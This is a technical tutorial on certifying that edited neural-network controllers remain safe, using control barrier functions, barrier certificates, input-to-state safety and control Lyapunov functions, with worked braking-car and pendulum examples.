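# Certifying that an edited learned controller keeps safe states safe: control barrier and control Lyapunov methods for nonlinear systems

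## Safe sets, learned controllers and what an edit changes

A controller is the part of a machine that takes in measurements and returns a command for the motors, the brakes or the rudder. In a learned controller, a trained function, nearly always a neural network, computes that command. Engineers usually change this function after it is first approved. They train it further on new data, correct a fault found in use, or replace it with a newer network, and any such change is an edit. A proof that the original controller keeps the machine out of dangerous states does not cover the edited one, which needs its own argument. The basic tool for that argument has been available in control theory since the 1940s.

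### A car that has to stop

The state of a system is a list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, fixes everything the system will do. Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Its state x consists of the gap p to the obstacle, in metres, and the closing speed v, in metres per second. The input u is the braking in m/s². The brakes deliver 5 at most, and a negative u means that the car accelerates. With a prime for the rate of change over time, the dynamics are

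p' = −v, v' = −u.

A run ends when the car comes to rest, so v never turns negative.

These dynamics have the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u, with f(x) = (−v, 0) and g(x) = (0, −1). This form is called control-affine because the input u enters linearly, though f and g may be nonlinear. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) assume it throughout their survey *Control Barrier Functions*, as does most work on certifying controllers.

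A controller is a function k that returns an input for each state. Substituting u = k(x) into the dynamics gives the closed loop, x' = f(x) + g(x)k(x), which depends only on the state. If the right-hand side is locally Lipschitz (near any given state, it changes by at most some fixed multiple of the change in the state), each starting state determines exactly one trajectory.

### Outside the unsafe set now, and outside it for good

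In the example, the unsafe set contains every state with p < 0, where the car has run into the obstacle. Stopping with the bumper exactly against the obstacle counts as safe, an idealisation that keeps the formulas short.

A car 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s is outside the unsafe set, but it will hit the obstacle within two seconds even at full braking, because it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. So p ≥ 0 can hold now without continuing to hold. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (Dai, Gan and colleagues, 2013) notes, using terms from program verification, that a safety requirement is in general an invariant but not an inductive one. It may hold at every state that a safe system reaches, yet the dynamics do not preserve it from every state in which it holds.

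What the dynamics can preserve is a smaller set. Define

h(x) = p − v²/(2b), with b = 4.

A car that brakes from speed v at a steady b = 4 m/s² travels v²/(2b) metres before it stops, so h is the gap that would remain. The certified set C contains the states with h ≥ 0. The values for a closing speed of 20 m/s are as follows.

| Gap p | h | Outcome at full braking (5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 10 m | stops with 20 m to spare |
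| 45 m | −5 m | stops with 5 m to spare |
| 30 m | −20 m | hits the obstacle after 2 s, at 10 m/s |

In the middle row, the state lies outside C but the car can still avoid the collision, so being outside a certified set does not prove that a state is dangerous. The largest set from which the car can avoid the collision is p ≥ v²/10. Choosing b = 4 instead of 5 makes C smaller than this set but keeps 1 m/s² of braking in reserve.

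A set is forward invariant under a closed loop if every trajectory that starts in the set stays there for as long as the trajectory exists. Ames and colleagues define safety as this property. A weaker property, controlled invariance, requires only that some controller within the input limits could keep the state in the set. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) breaks controlled invariance into three requirements: the set lies inside the safe states, a permitted input exists throughout the set, and that input does not push the state across the boundary. The car's set C meets all three with constant braking at 4, regardless of what the neural network does. An edit can change only whether the network actually brakes that hard.

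### Nagumo's condition

To leave a set, a trajectory has to cross its boundary. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo turned that observation into a test in 1942: a closed set is forward invariant exactly when, at each point of its boundary, the direction of motion points into the set or along its edge. For a set of the form h(x) ≥ 0 this becomes

C is forward invariant ⇔ h'(x) ≥ 0 at every x with h(x) = 0,

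where h' is the rate of change of h along the closed loop. The equivalence needs a locally Lipschitz closed loop and a gradient of h that does not vanish on the boundary. If the boundary has corners, as it does when a network built from straight pieces defines the set, the general statement uses the tangent cone. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) defines this cone at x as the directions z for which the distance from x + τz to the set becomes negligible compared with τ as τ shrinks to zero.

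For the car the gradient of h is (1, −v/4), which is never zero, and the chain rule gives

h' = −v + (v/4)u = v(u − 4)/4.

So Nagumo's condition requires only that the controller brake at 4 m/s² or more wherever h = 0 and the car is still moving.

Because the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, it marks out which edits matter. An engineer may rewrite the commands deep inside C, where h is large, and C stays invariant as long as the new closed loop is still locally Lipschitz. An edit that brings the braking below 4 at a single moving state on the boundary destroys the invariance. (Real checks are usually less forgiving about the interior, for reasons that come up below.)

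### Barrier certificates

Often one wants to show less than the invariance of a particular set, namely that trajectories from some set of starting states X₀ never reach the unsafe set Xᵤ. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed to do this with a single function B, the barrier certificate, which satisfies three conditions:

1. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
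2. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
3. B'(x) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

B starts at or below zero and cannot rise through zero, so the trajectory never reaches the region where B is positive. This argument doesn't require solving the differential equations or computing the reachable set. It also covers disturbances if the third condition holds for every disturbance in a stated range. For the car, B = −h works, with any subset of C as the starting set.

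Taken literally, the conditions are slightly too weak. Let x' = 1, start at x = −1, call x ≥ 1 unsafe and take B = x³. The only zero of B is at x = 0, where B' = 3x² = 0, so all three conditions hold, yet the trajectory reaches the unsafe set after two seconds. The example violates Nagumo's proviso because the gradient of B vanishes where the trajectory crosses B = 0. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier statement of the main theorem on control barrier functions also omitted this proviso.

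One repair is to require B' < 0 instead of B' ≤ 0 on the zero level. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) uses this strict version and proves by contradiction that it keeps trajectories out of unsafe states. If a trajectory reached an unsafe state, B would have gone from non-positive to positive, and there would have been a last moment at which B was zero. Because B was positive after that moment, B' could not have been negative at that moment, which contradicts the third condition.

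Another repair, also in Prajna and Jadbabaie, requires B' ≤ 0 at every state, not only where B = 0. The certificates that satisfy this condition form a convex set, which makes them much easier to search for by computer. But in the example, B' = v(4 − u)/4, so the car would have to brake at 4 m/s² or more whenever it moves, whether the obstacle is 5 m or 500 m away. Dai and colleagues derive intermediate conditions that let B rise while it is still well below zero and keep the search convex.

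Digital controllers act in steps, so the sampled state can leave C without ever landing on its boundary. Suppose the car is at 50.5 m and 20 m/s, so that h = 0.5, and the controller applies no braking for a tenth of a second. The car covers 2 m and h drops to −1.5, so no sampled state has h = 0. In discrete time the third condition must therefore hold throughout the set, and it becomes the requirement that if B(x) ≤ 0, then B ≤ 0 at the next state too. Prajna and Jadbabaie state this condition for the sudden jumps of hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with switching, and a discrete-time loop consists only of jumps. The condition doesn't cover what happens between samples. Checking the continuous-time condition only at the sampling instants doesn't cover the intervals either, so Chaubey and colleagues add an explicit margin.

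Finding a certificate proves that a system is safe, but, as Dai and colleagues point out, failing to find a polynomial B does not prove that it is unsafe. Converse theorems show that, under moderate assumptions, safe systems do have certificates. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect that most safe systems of practical interest have one, though it still has to be found.

### What an edit does to a network

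Edits differ in how much of the function they change. Fine-tuning continues the training and shifts most of the weights a little. Replacement discards the network. A local patch overrides the commands in one region of states and aims to leave the rest unchanged. *Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) defines repair as a search for the smallest parameter change that corrects a controller at one known bad state while preserving an existing proof of safety for a set of states that excludes it. The paper contrasts this with the usual practice of alternating between retraining and verification, in which each round of training can restore one safety property and undo another.

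Repair is difficult because a network has no parameters reserved for particular states. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which is the same for every input, then adds a constant vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). Suppose one neuron of the car's network computes max(0, v − 10) and the output layer multiplies this by 0.45. Passengers complain of harsh braking 200 m from the obstacle, and an engineer lowers the 0.45 to 0.43. At 20 m/s, this reduces the braking by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 m/s² at a gap of 200 m, as the engineer intended, but also at 50 m, because this neuron does not depend on p.

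At 50 m and 20 m/s the car is on the boundary of C. If the old braking command there was 4.1 m/s², h was growing at 0.5 m/s. The new command is 3.9 m/s², so h shrinks at 0.5 m/s and the certified set is no longer invariant. A car that kept braking at 3.9 m/s² would need 51.3 m to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s. The car might still stop in time, since the network may well command more braking a moment later, but the proof that it will stay safe no longer holds.

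After the controller k is edited, only the barrier certificate's condition on the rate of change has to be proved again, because it contains k. The first two conditions do not depend on k, and neither does the controlled invariance of C. A control barrier function, the subject of the next section, uses this separation to describe which inputs are safe at each state before anyone has chosen a controller.

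### Four strengths of guarantee

Papers on safe control use the word "safe" for claims of very different strength, and an edit affects each of them differently.

Forward invariance and barrier certificates guarantee safety for all time. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) states the guarantee for systems with learned parts: no trajectory from the starting set reaches an unsafe state, in finite or infinite time. The guarantee depends on the model being accurate, and it covers trajectories only while they stay in the region where the conditions have been checked.

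A finite-horizon guarantee covers the next T steps or seconds. Santa Cruz and colleagues use this kind. Computing reachable sets usually yields it too, because the approximation error can blow up as the horizon grows, as Zhao and colleagues note. A short horizon can certify very little. For example, the car at 30 m and 20 m/s counts as safe over a one-second horizon, even though it can't avoid a collision later.

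Some guarantees hold with a stated probability, and their meaning depends on what is random. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) gives a condition under which the probability of leaving the safe set within the horizon is at most ε from every starting state. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) treats deterministic systems with partly unknown dynamics, where only the starting state is random. A 95 per cent guarantee of this second kind can still allow certain failure from one in twenty of the starting states drawn.

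Their paper also shows how an edit can invalidate a statistical guarantee. The usual procedure runs a controller from n random starts, records the largest model error in each run, and uses a high order statistic of these errors as a bound r for the next run. With 99 runs and a 95 per cent target, r is the 95th smallest error. The bound is valid for runs of the controller that produced the data. In their example the true system is x' = −(1 + x)u, the engineer's model is x' = u, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. The controller that gathers the data applies a constant negative input and is safe from every start. A new controller, built to be safe under the model with a margin of r, must apply u ≥ r at x = 0. The true system then moves at −u and leaves the safe set. The model error there is 2u, which is at least twice r.

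The weakest claim is that no violation occurred in tests. Zhao and colleagues plot 50 simulated runs of a steering controller from random starts, but they rely on a solver to check the certificate's conditions over the whole continuous region, because a network that meets those conditions at the sampled points may violate them in between. Fifty clean runs from independent random starts would, at 95 per cent confidence, rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. Tests are even weaker evidence for the edited car, because the commands that matter for C lie along a thin curve of states, and tests designed to confirm gentler braking at 200 m might never come near it.

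## Testing an edited controller against a control barrier function

Nagumo's condition is awkward as a test because it constrains the controller only where h = 0, a surface that a trajectory crosses in an instant. A controller that changes its behaviour only there has to change it abruptly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, note that earlier methods built on boundary conditions gave discontinuous commands, which can chatter (switch rapidly back and forth). They instead impose an inequality on the input at every state in the set, loose in the interior and tighter towards the edge. An engineer can check any edited controller against this inequality.

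### The condition

For control-affine dynamics, the chain rule splits the rate of change of h into two parts:

h'(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u.

L_f h, the gradient of h multiplied by f, is the rate at which h changes when the input is zero. L_g h, the gradient of h multiplied by g, measures how strongly the input affects that rate. For the car, L_f h = −v and L_g h = v/4.

The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state x in some region D around C, a permitted input u exists with

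L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = ah for a positive constant a. An input is admissible at x if it satisfies the inequality there. Deep inside C the right-hand side is very negative, so h may decrease quickly. On the boundary it is zero, which recovers Nagumo's condition, and outside C it is positive, so h must increase.

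Let h be a CBF on D whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary of C. The main theorem, as Ames and colleagues state it in their 2019 survey, is that every Lipschitz controller that picks an admissible input at each state of D keeps C forward invariant. Such a controller also makes C asymptotically stable, meaning that a state pushed slightly outside C moves back towards it.

With a = 0.5, the car's condition is v(u − 4)/4 ≥ −0.5h, or

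u ≥ 4 − 2h/v.

Full braking at 5 m/s² satisfies this everywhere in C, so h is a CBF for the car. At 20 m/s, the condition requires less braking as the distance increases.

| Gap p | h | Least admissible braking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0 m | 4 m/s² |
| 60 m | 10 m | 3 m/s² |
| 70 m | 20 m | 2 m/s² |
| 90 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² |

At 200 m, where the passengers complained, the formula gives −11 m/s², so gentler braking there is no problem at all.

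The engineer chooses the constant a, and some edited controllers fail the test only because a is too small. Suppose an edit leaves the car braking at 1.5 m/s² at 70 m. Then h falls at 12.5 m/s, but a = 0.5 allows only 10 m/s. Raising a to 0.625 makes the command admissible, and every command that was already admissible inside C remains so. However, a large a lets the car approach the boundary quickly and brake late and abruptly. On the boundary, the choice of a makes no difference because α(0) = 0 for every a.

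### Why the condition is enough

Follow h along a trajectory of the closed loop. If h' ≥ −ah at every moment, then

d/dt (e^{at} h) = e^{at} (h' + ah) ≥ 0,

so e^{at} h never decreases, and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^{−at}.

A trajectory that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0. If the car starts with h = 20 m, h is still at least 7.4 m after two seconds.

For a general α, the comparison lemma gives the same guarantee. It bounds h(t) from below by the solution of y' = −α(y) that starts from the same value, and y cannot cross zero because −α(y) is zero at y = 0 and positive for y < 0. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues use this lemma for a related kind of barrier function that grows without limit at the boundary of C. For the kind used here, they apply Nagumo's theorem, since the condition gives h' ≥ 0 on the boundary.

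The comparison argument also bounds how fast h can fall. When α is linear and the condition holds on an open region around C, the argument doesn't need the assumption about the gradient. The earlier counterexample, x' = 1 with h = −x³, fails the linear condition. Just inside the boundary, h falls at a rate of 3x², but the condition allows at most a|x|³, which is far smaller near zero.

### What an edit leaves standing

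The definition of a CBF involves the dynamics, the permitted inputs, h and α, but not the controller, so editing the network cannot stop h from being a CBF. The same admissible inputs apply when testing the original network, its fine-tuned version or a replacement from another supplier.

Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (*ShieldNN*, 2020) compute which steering angles are admissible at each orientation for a simplified model of a four-wheeled vehicle near a disk-shaped obstacle. They use only the vehicle's geometry, its steering limit and the barrier function. Checking safety then means checking whether the controller's output lies in the admissible set at every state. They call the resulting safety filter controller-agnostic because they can attach it to any memoryless controller.

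A barrier certificate applies to one specific closed loop. For instance, in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) train a neural controller and a barrier function jointly, and their guarantee covers the resulting closed loop. Editing the controller changes that loop, so the certificate has to be rechecked.

If a barrier function h satisfies h' ≥ −α(h) under one controller that respects the input limits, then h is also a CBF, because that controller's commands are admissible inputs that satisfy the inequality. An engineer can therefore keep a function found with the old network and test the new network against it. The test is still necessary because a CBF guarantees only that such inputs exist, and the edited network may not output them.

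A change to the machine can invalidate a CBF. If worn brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s², then at 50 m and 20 m/s no permitted input reaches the required 4 m/s², and h is no longer a CBF whatever the network does. A carelessly chosen h can require too much braking from the start. The 2016 paper begins with a driving rule that keeps the gap above the distance travelled in 1.8 seconds, which gives h = p − 1.8v. For the stationary obstacle, h' = −v + 1.8u, so at 20 m/s the car would have to brake at 11.1 m/s² on the boundary. In simulations of their cruise controller, Ames and colleagues found that a rule of this kind required forces beyond the usual comfort limits, and they replaced it with barrier functions based on braking distance, like the car's.

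The theorem also requires the controller to be Lipschitz. Any ReLU network meets this condition, but a local patch that switches commands abruptly at the edge of its region violates it, and the theorem then does not apply even if every command is admissible. The conditions on the dynamics, such as the requirement that the input appear in h', come later.

### An edit that fails

At 50 m and 20 m/s, the car is on the boundary of C, where the condition requires h' to be at least zero. The original network brakes at 4.5 m/s², which gives h' = 2.5 m/s. An edit lowers the braking command to 3.5 m/s², which gives h' = −2.5 m/s. The edited controller therefore fails the test at this state, and C is no longer forward invariant.

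Whether the car hits the obstacle depends on later commands, which the test has not checked. If the car keeps braking at 3.5 m/s², it needs 57 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. If the network switches to full braking immediately, the car stops in 40 m, 10 m short of the obstacle. Switching after two seconds at 3.5 m/s² also avoids a collision, because the car is then 17 m from the obstacle and moving at 13 m/s, and full braking stops it in 16.9 m.

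So a failed test costs the engineer the proof, and possibly nothing else.

### How large an edit the test tolerates

It would be convenient to know in advance how far a command may move. Define the slack of the original controller k at x as

s(x) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) k(x) + α(h(x)),

the amount by which its command over-satisfies the condition. An edit changes the command from k(x) to k(x) + e(x). The new slack is s(x) + L_g h(x) e(x), because the input enters linearly. In the worst case e points directly against L_g h and takes away ‖L_g h‖ ‖e‖. The edited command is therefore admissible whenever

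‖e(x)‖ ≤ s(x) / ‖L_g h(x)‖.

At 50 m and 20 m/s, the slack is 2.5 m/s and L_g h is 5, so the tolerated edit is 2.5/5 = 0.5 m/s², which lets braking drop from 4.5 to 4 m/s². With a single input, this is the distance to the least admissible command, so the table would work as well. The formula is useful when there are several inputs, or when the engineer knows the size of an edit but not its direction.

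The bound is cautious about direction. Harder braking always passes the car's test, however large the change, and with several inputs the components of e at right angles to L_g h are free. The barrier function of Ferlez and colleagues shows an extreme case. It doesn't depend on the vehicle's speed, so the acceleration command has no effect on h', and an edit to that command passes at any size as long as the speed stays within its assumed limits. (Their steering angle enters the dynamics nonlinearly, so for steering the formula would need a Lipschitz constant in place of L_g h.)

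Successive edits also use up the same slack. Six rounds of fine-tuning that each take off 0.1 m/s² at the boundary are individually within a tolerance of 0.5 m/s², but together they take off 0.6 m/s² and exceed it. The engineer has to measure each round's change from the last controller whose slack was computed, or recompute the slack.

### From commands to weights

Engineers edit weights, and the commands follow. For the last layer the translation is easy. In the networks that Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021) repair in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, no activation function follows the output layer, so the command is

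k(x) = W z(x) + b,

where z(x) is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute. Changing W by ΔW moves the command by ΔW z(x), whose size is at most ‖ΔW‖ ‖z(x)‖. If the features have norm at most 10 and the tolerated edit is 0.5 m/s², any weight change of norm up to 0.5/10 = 0.05 is safe to make. A change to b counts directly against the same 0.5. Clipping the output to the brake limits does no harm here, since clipping cannot push two commands further apart.

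In the previous section's edit, the original command on the boundary was 4.1 m/s², which left a tolerance of 0.1 m/s². The neuron's output at 20 m/s was 10, so the bound allowed the weight to change by at most 0.01, but the engineer changed it by 0.02.

The bound for all of C, rather than one state, is the smallest value of s(x) / (‖L_g h(x)‖ ‖z(x)‖) over the set. A single state with no slack makes this bound zero, and computing it for a real network is itself a verification problem. The bound may also be much too strict, since it allows for the worst direction, the largest features and the tightest slack all occurring together.

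Edits to earlier layers pass through the activation functions and the layers above. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and output weights of norm 1, changing the first-layer weights by ΔW moves the command by at most ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖, because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The state (50, 20) has norm 54, so the tolerance falls to about 0.009. For deeper networks, the calculation includes one more weight norm per layer, and the tolerance soon becomes too small to use. Even small weight changes need such a calculation, because Majd and colleagues warn that a minimal change which corrects one input may shift the network's output substantially at others.

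### Edits that exceed the slack

An edit that goes over its tolerance by a little ought to do only a little damage. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, make this precise. They suppose that the engineer intended the command k(x) but the system receives k(x) + d(t), where d is an unknown disturbance of bounded size. The set C is input-to-state safe if a larger set,

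h(x) ≥ −γ(δ),

stays forward invariant under every disturbance of size at most δ. The function γ is increasing and γ(0) = 0, so the larger set shrinks back to C as the disturbance disappears.

For a linear α the size follows in two lines. Let the original controller just meet the condition, with no slack, and let ‖L_g h‖ be at most G. With a disturbance of size δ,

h' ≥ −ah − Gδ.

The right-hand side is zero at h = −Gδ/a, so trajectories cannot cross that level downwards. For the car at speeds up to 20 m/s, G = 5. If an edit falls short of the admissible braking by 0.1 m/s², h therefore cannot fall below −5 × 0.1/0.5 = −1 m. The actual drop is smaller because v/4 shrinks as the car slows. In a numerical integration starting at 50 m and 20 m/s, the lowest value of h is about −0.5 m.

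The larger set, h ≥ −1, extends a metre further and includes positions past the obstacle, because it allows p < 0 at low speed. In the run just described, the car touches the obstacle at about 1.6 m/s. To use the result, an engineer has to add the one-metre margin beforehand by certifying p − 1 − v²/8 instead of p − v²/8, so that the enlarged set is the old C.

The argument also requires the original controller to meet the condition slightly outside C, where meeting it takes extra braking to bring the car back. A controller that always brakes at exactly 4 m/s² keeps C invariant but never returns the car to C from outside. If its command is lowered to 3.9 m/s², as in the earlier example, the car starting from the boundary at 20 m/s overshoots by 1.3 m, which is more than the supposed maximum.

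Here the brake limit gets in the way. At the edge of the enlarged set, where h = −1, the condition asks for

u ≥ 4 + 2/v.

At 20 m/s this is 4.1 m/s². At 2 m/s it is 5 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver, and at 1 m/s it is 6 m/s². Below 2 m/s no controller can satisfy the condition there, so the theorem does not apply to the set h ≥ −1. Kolathaya and Ames avoid such cases by limiting the disturbance so that the larger set stays inside the region D where the condition can hold. For the car, D extends only to h = −v/2. This boundary approaches the boundary of C as the car's speed falls to zero, so no fixed enlargement of C fits inside D.

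Checking the boundary directly shows that the conclusion still holds in this example. Any braking of 4 m/s² or more keeps h from falling, so a controller that brakes fully whenever it cannot meet the condition still keeps the car in the larger set after the edit reduces its braking by 0.1 m/s². This is specific to this car and does not follow from the general result.

### Building in room for later edits

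The estimate above assumed a bound on ‖L_g h‖. Without one, a small error can make the state diverge. Kolathaya and Ames give the system x' = −x + x²u with the safe set x ≤ 2 and h = 2 − x. The controller u = 0 is safe, with a slack of 2 at the boundary. Since ‖L_g h‖ = x² = 4 there, the tolerated edit is 0.5. They apply a constant disturbance of 1, which acts more strongly the further the state gets from the safe set. Starting from x = 2, the state reaches infinity after about 0.7 time units, so no enlarged set contains it.

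Their remedy is to add L_g h to the command (transposed, if there are several inputs), which pushes h upwards hardest where the input matters most. The worst case then becomes

h' ≥ −α(h) + ‖L_g h‖² − ‖L_g h‖ δ ≥ −α(h) − δ²/4,

where the last step completes the square. The unknown ‖L_g h‖ has gone, and for α(h) = ah the enlargement is δ²/(4a). In the example, a disturbance of 1 now lets x reach 2.25 at most.

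*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) divides the added term by a constant ε, which changes the enlargement to εδ²/(4a). With ε = 10, the car's controller brakes v/40 harder than the least admissible command, or 0.5 m/s² harder at 20 m/s. In return, an edit of 0.1 m/s² enlarges the set by 5 cm instead of a metre.

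A smaller ε gives more protection but worsens performance. In a two-state example from Alan and colleagues, the disturbance has amplitude 3 and a = 1. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 cuts the enlargement from 2.25 to 0.225, but it also moves the point where the undisturbed system comes to rest from x₁ = 2 to x₁ = 11. Under the original controller, the system would have settled at x₁ = 1. They therefore let ε grow with h, so that the extra term is strong near the boundary and fades deep inside C. Their theory assumes that any input is available, but the car's braking is limited. On the boundary at 20 m/s, the total command 4 + 5/ε stays within the brake limit only if ε is at least 5.

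Input-to-state safety seems the most useful part of the theory for an engineer who expects to fine-tune a controller repeatedly, because it lets her choose the reserve before the edits exist. It is less useful once a particular edit is known, because it guards against every disturbance of the same size, including the worst case, while the edit is a specific function of the state. Testing the edited network directly will often establish safety when the general bound cannot.

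An older result covers edits that vanish at the boundary. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) shows that if C is bounded or trajectories exist for all time, C stays invariant and attracting under perturbations that vanish on its boundary and grow slowly enough outside it. This agrees with Nagumo's condition on edits to the interior. Under small persistent perturbations, a slightly larger set is invariant and attracting instead. The paper proves that suitable bounds exist but doesn't give their values, which limits its use for certifying a particular edit.

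### Does every safe controller have a barrier function?

An edited controller that fails the condition for one or two choices of α may still be safe. In the 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues prove that if a closed loop keeps a compact (closed and bounded) set C invariant, then h satisfies the condition on C for some α. They construct this α from the fastest rate at which h falls among all states with 0 ≤ h ≤ r, for each r ≥ 0. This rate is finite because C is compact, and Nagumo's theorem implies that it is zero or less at r = 0. Any strictly increasing function that starts from zero and bounds this rate from above can serve as α.

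So when C is compact, a controller passes the test for some α if and only if it keeps C invariant. The car's C is unbounded because p has no upper limit, but with speeds capped at 20 m/s, the states with 0 ≤ h ≤ r form a bounded set and the same construction works. The resulting α is valid only on C, so it does not guarantee recovery from outside C, which input-to-state safety requires.

Compactness is not a technicality. The same paper gives the system

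x₁' = −x₂/2, x₂' = 1 − x₁³, with h = x₂ − x₁².

Here h' = x₁h + 1. On the boundary h' = 1, so trajectories there move inwards and C is invariant. But along any level set h = r > 0, h' tends to minus infinity as x₁ does, so no α can bound it from below. The closed loop is therefore safe, but we can't use the CBF condition with this h to prove it.

All of this concerns a given h, and an edited controller may be safe without keeping that h's set C invariant, as with the car that brakes at 3.5 m/s² and then at 5. For any closed loop, the set of states from which it never reaches the unsafe set is invariant, because each later state on a safe trajectory is itself a safe place to start. But there may be no differentiable h that describes this set, and the converse theorem assumes that such an h exists.

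The 2019 survey offers a way to look for one. Ames and colleagues fix a manoeuvre, follow it from each state, and define h as the smallest clearance along the way. With the gap p as the clearance and steady braking at 4 m/s² as the manoeuvre, the result is p − v²/8, the function used all along. An engineer can put the edited controller in the place of the manoeuvre. For a car that always brakes at 3.5 m/s² this gives

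h = p − v²/7,

and at 20 m/s the edited car is safe from 57.1 m outwards, though not from 50 m. The edit has made the certified set smaller without emptying it.

The construction is harder for a neural network. The survey's theorem requires the closed loop to be continuously differentiable and each trajectory to have a unique point of smallest clearance. The kinks in a ReLU network usually violate the first requirement. Without a closed form, computing h requires simulating the closed loop from every state of interest. Testing other controllers against h also requires its gradient, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows.

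## Control Lyapunov functions and the regions they keep invariant

The barrier condition does not restrict where in the safe set a system ends up. A car that stops 40 m short of the obstacle satisfies it, and so does one that creeps right up to the obstacle. Many controllers also have a target, such as an upright pendulum or a hovering drone. Engineers usually prove that a controller reaches its target with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory, which Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892. The same proof certifies a nested family of invariant sets, and after an edit to the controller an engineer can often fall back on a smaller set.

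### The decrease condition

Let x* be the target state. A function V is a control Lyapunov function (CLF) on a region around x* if V(x*) = 0, V is positive at every other state of the region, and at each of those states some permitted input u satisfies

L_f V(x) + L_g V(x) u < 0.

The left-hand side is V', the rate of change of V. As with a CBF, the definition doesn't depend on the controller, so V remains a CLF after the controller is edited.

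Take a motor that holds a pendulum upright in thick oil. Friction dominates the motion, so the lean θ from the vertical is the whole state. In suitable units,

θ' = sin θ + u, with |u| ≤ 1,

where a torque of 1 is just enough to hold the pendulum horizontal. With V = θ²/2 the chain rule gives V' = θ(sin θ + u). Full torque against the lean makes this negative at every lean below 90° other than zero, so V is a CLF there.

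Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that a control-affine system has a smooth CLF exactly when some feedback controller, continuous except possibly at the target, stabilises it. Eduardo Sontag gave an explicit controller in 1989. For a single input, with a = L_f V and b = L_g V, it is

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b, and u = 0 where b = 0.

Substituting this into V' = a + bu gives −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative. The formula assumes unlimited inputs, so for the pendulum at 45° it gives a torque of 1.76, which the motor cannot deliver.

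### Why sublevel sets are invariant

For a fixed level c, let S be the set of states with V(x) ≤ c. Suppose S is closed and bounded and that, under a given controller, V' < 0 everywhere in S except at the target. Then h = c − V is increasing wherever V = c, so S is forward invariant by Nagumo's condition.

The trajectory also converges to the target. For any ε > 0, the part of S where V ≥ ε is closed and bounded and excludes the target, so V falls there at a rate of at least r for some r > 0. V therefore drops below ε along the trajectory within c/r seconds.

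V has to decrease everywhere in S. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) applies this rule to a controller that levitates an iron ball. It computes the set of states where V decreases. Any sublevel set of V that lies inside this set, except for the target, is an estimate of the region of attraction (the states from which the system converges to the target).

In discrete time the condition becomes V(next state) < V(x), and a trajectory can jump out of the region the verifier has checked. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, handle this by surrounding the checked box with a margin wide enough to contain every one-step successor. They choose c below the smallest value of V in the margin, so a jump there from the region V ≤ c would increase V, which the condition forbids.

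None of this involves the unsafe set. Suppose a robot in the plane moves straight towards the origin, with x' = −x and V = ‖x‖², and a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m stands 2 m from the origin. A robot that starts 4 m out, directly behind the obstacle, drives through it while V falls the whole way. The sublevel sets prove safety only for V < 1.5² = 2.25, where they contain no part of the obstacle. (Obstacles can also rule out convergence from every safe state, whatever the controller.)

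### An edit that shrinks the certified region

To test an edited controller, an engineer keeps V and checks that it still decreases on the chosen sublevel set. The slack is now −V', so an edit e(x) passes at a state whenever

‖e(x)‖ < −V'(x) / ‖L_g V(x)‖.

Suppose the pendulum's network applies a torque of 2θ against the lean, capped at 0.8. Fine-tuning for lower energy use reduces the cap to 0.5. Leans beyond 60° are unsafe.

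| Lean | Torque that balances gravity | Original torque | Edited torque | Motion after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.35 | returns |
| 20° | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.50 | returns |
| 40° | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.50 | falls |
| 55° | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.50 | falls |

At 40° the tolerance is 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16, but the edit removes 0.30. The original controller is certified for every lean below 53.1°, where sin θ = 0.8, while the edited one is certified only below 30°. A pendulum released at 40° returns to upright under the original controller but passes 60° after about 1.4 seconds under the edited one. The two controllers are identical below 14.3°, so the edit doesn't affect stability near upright.

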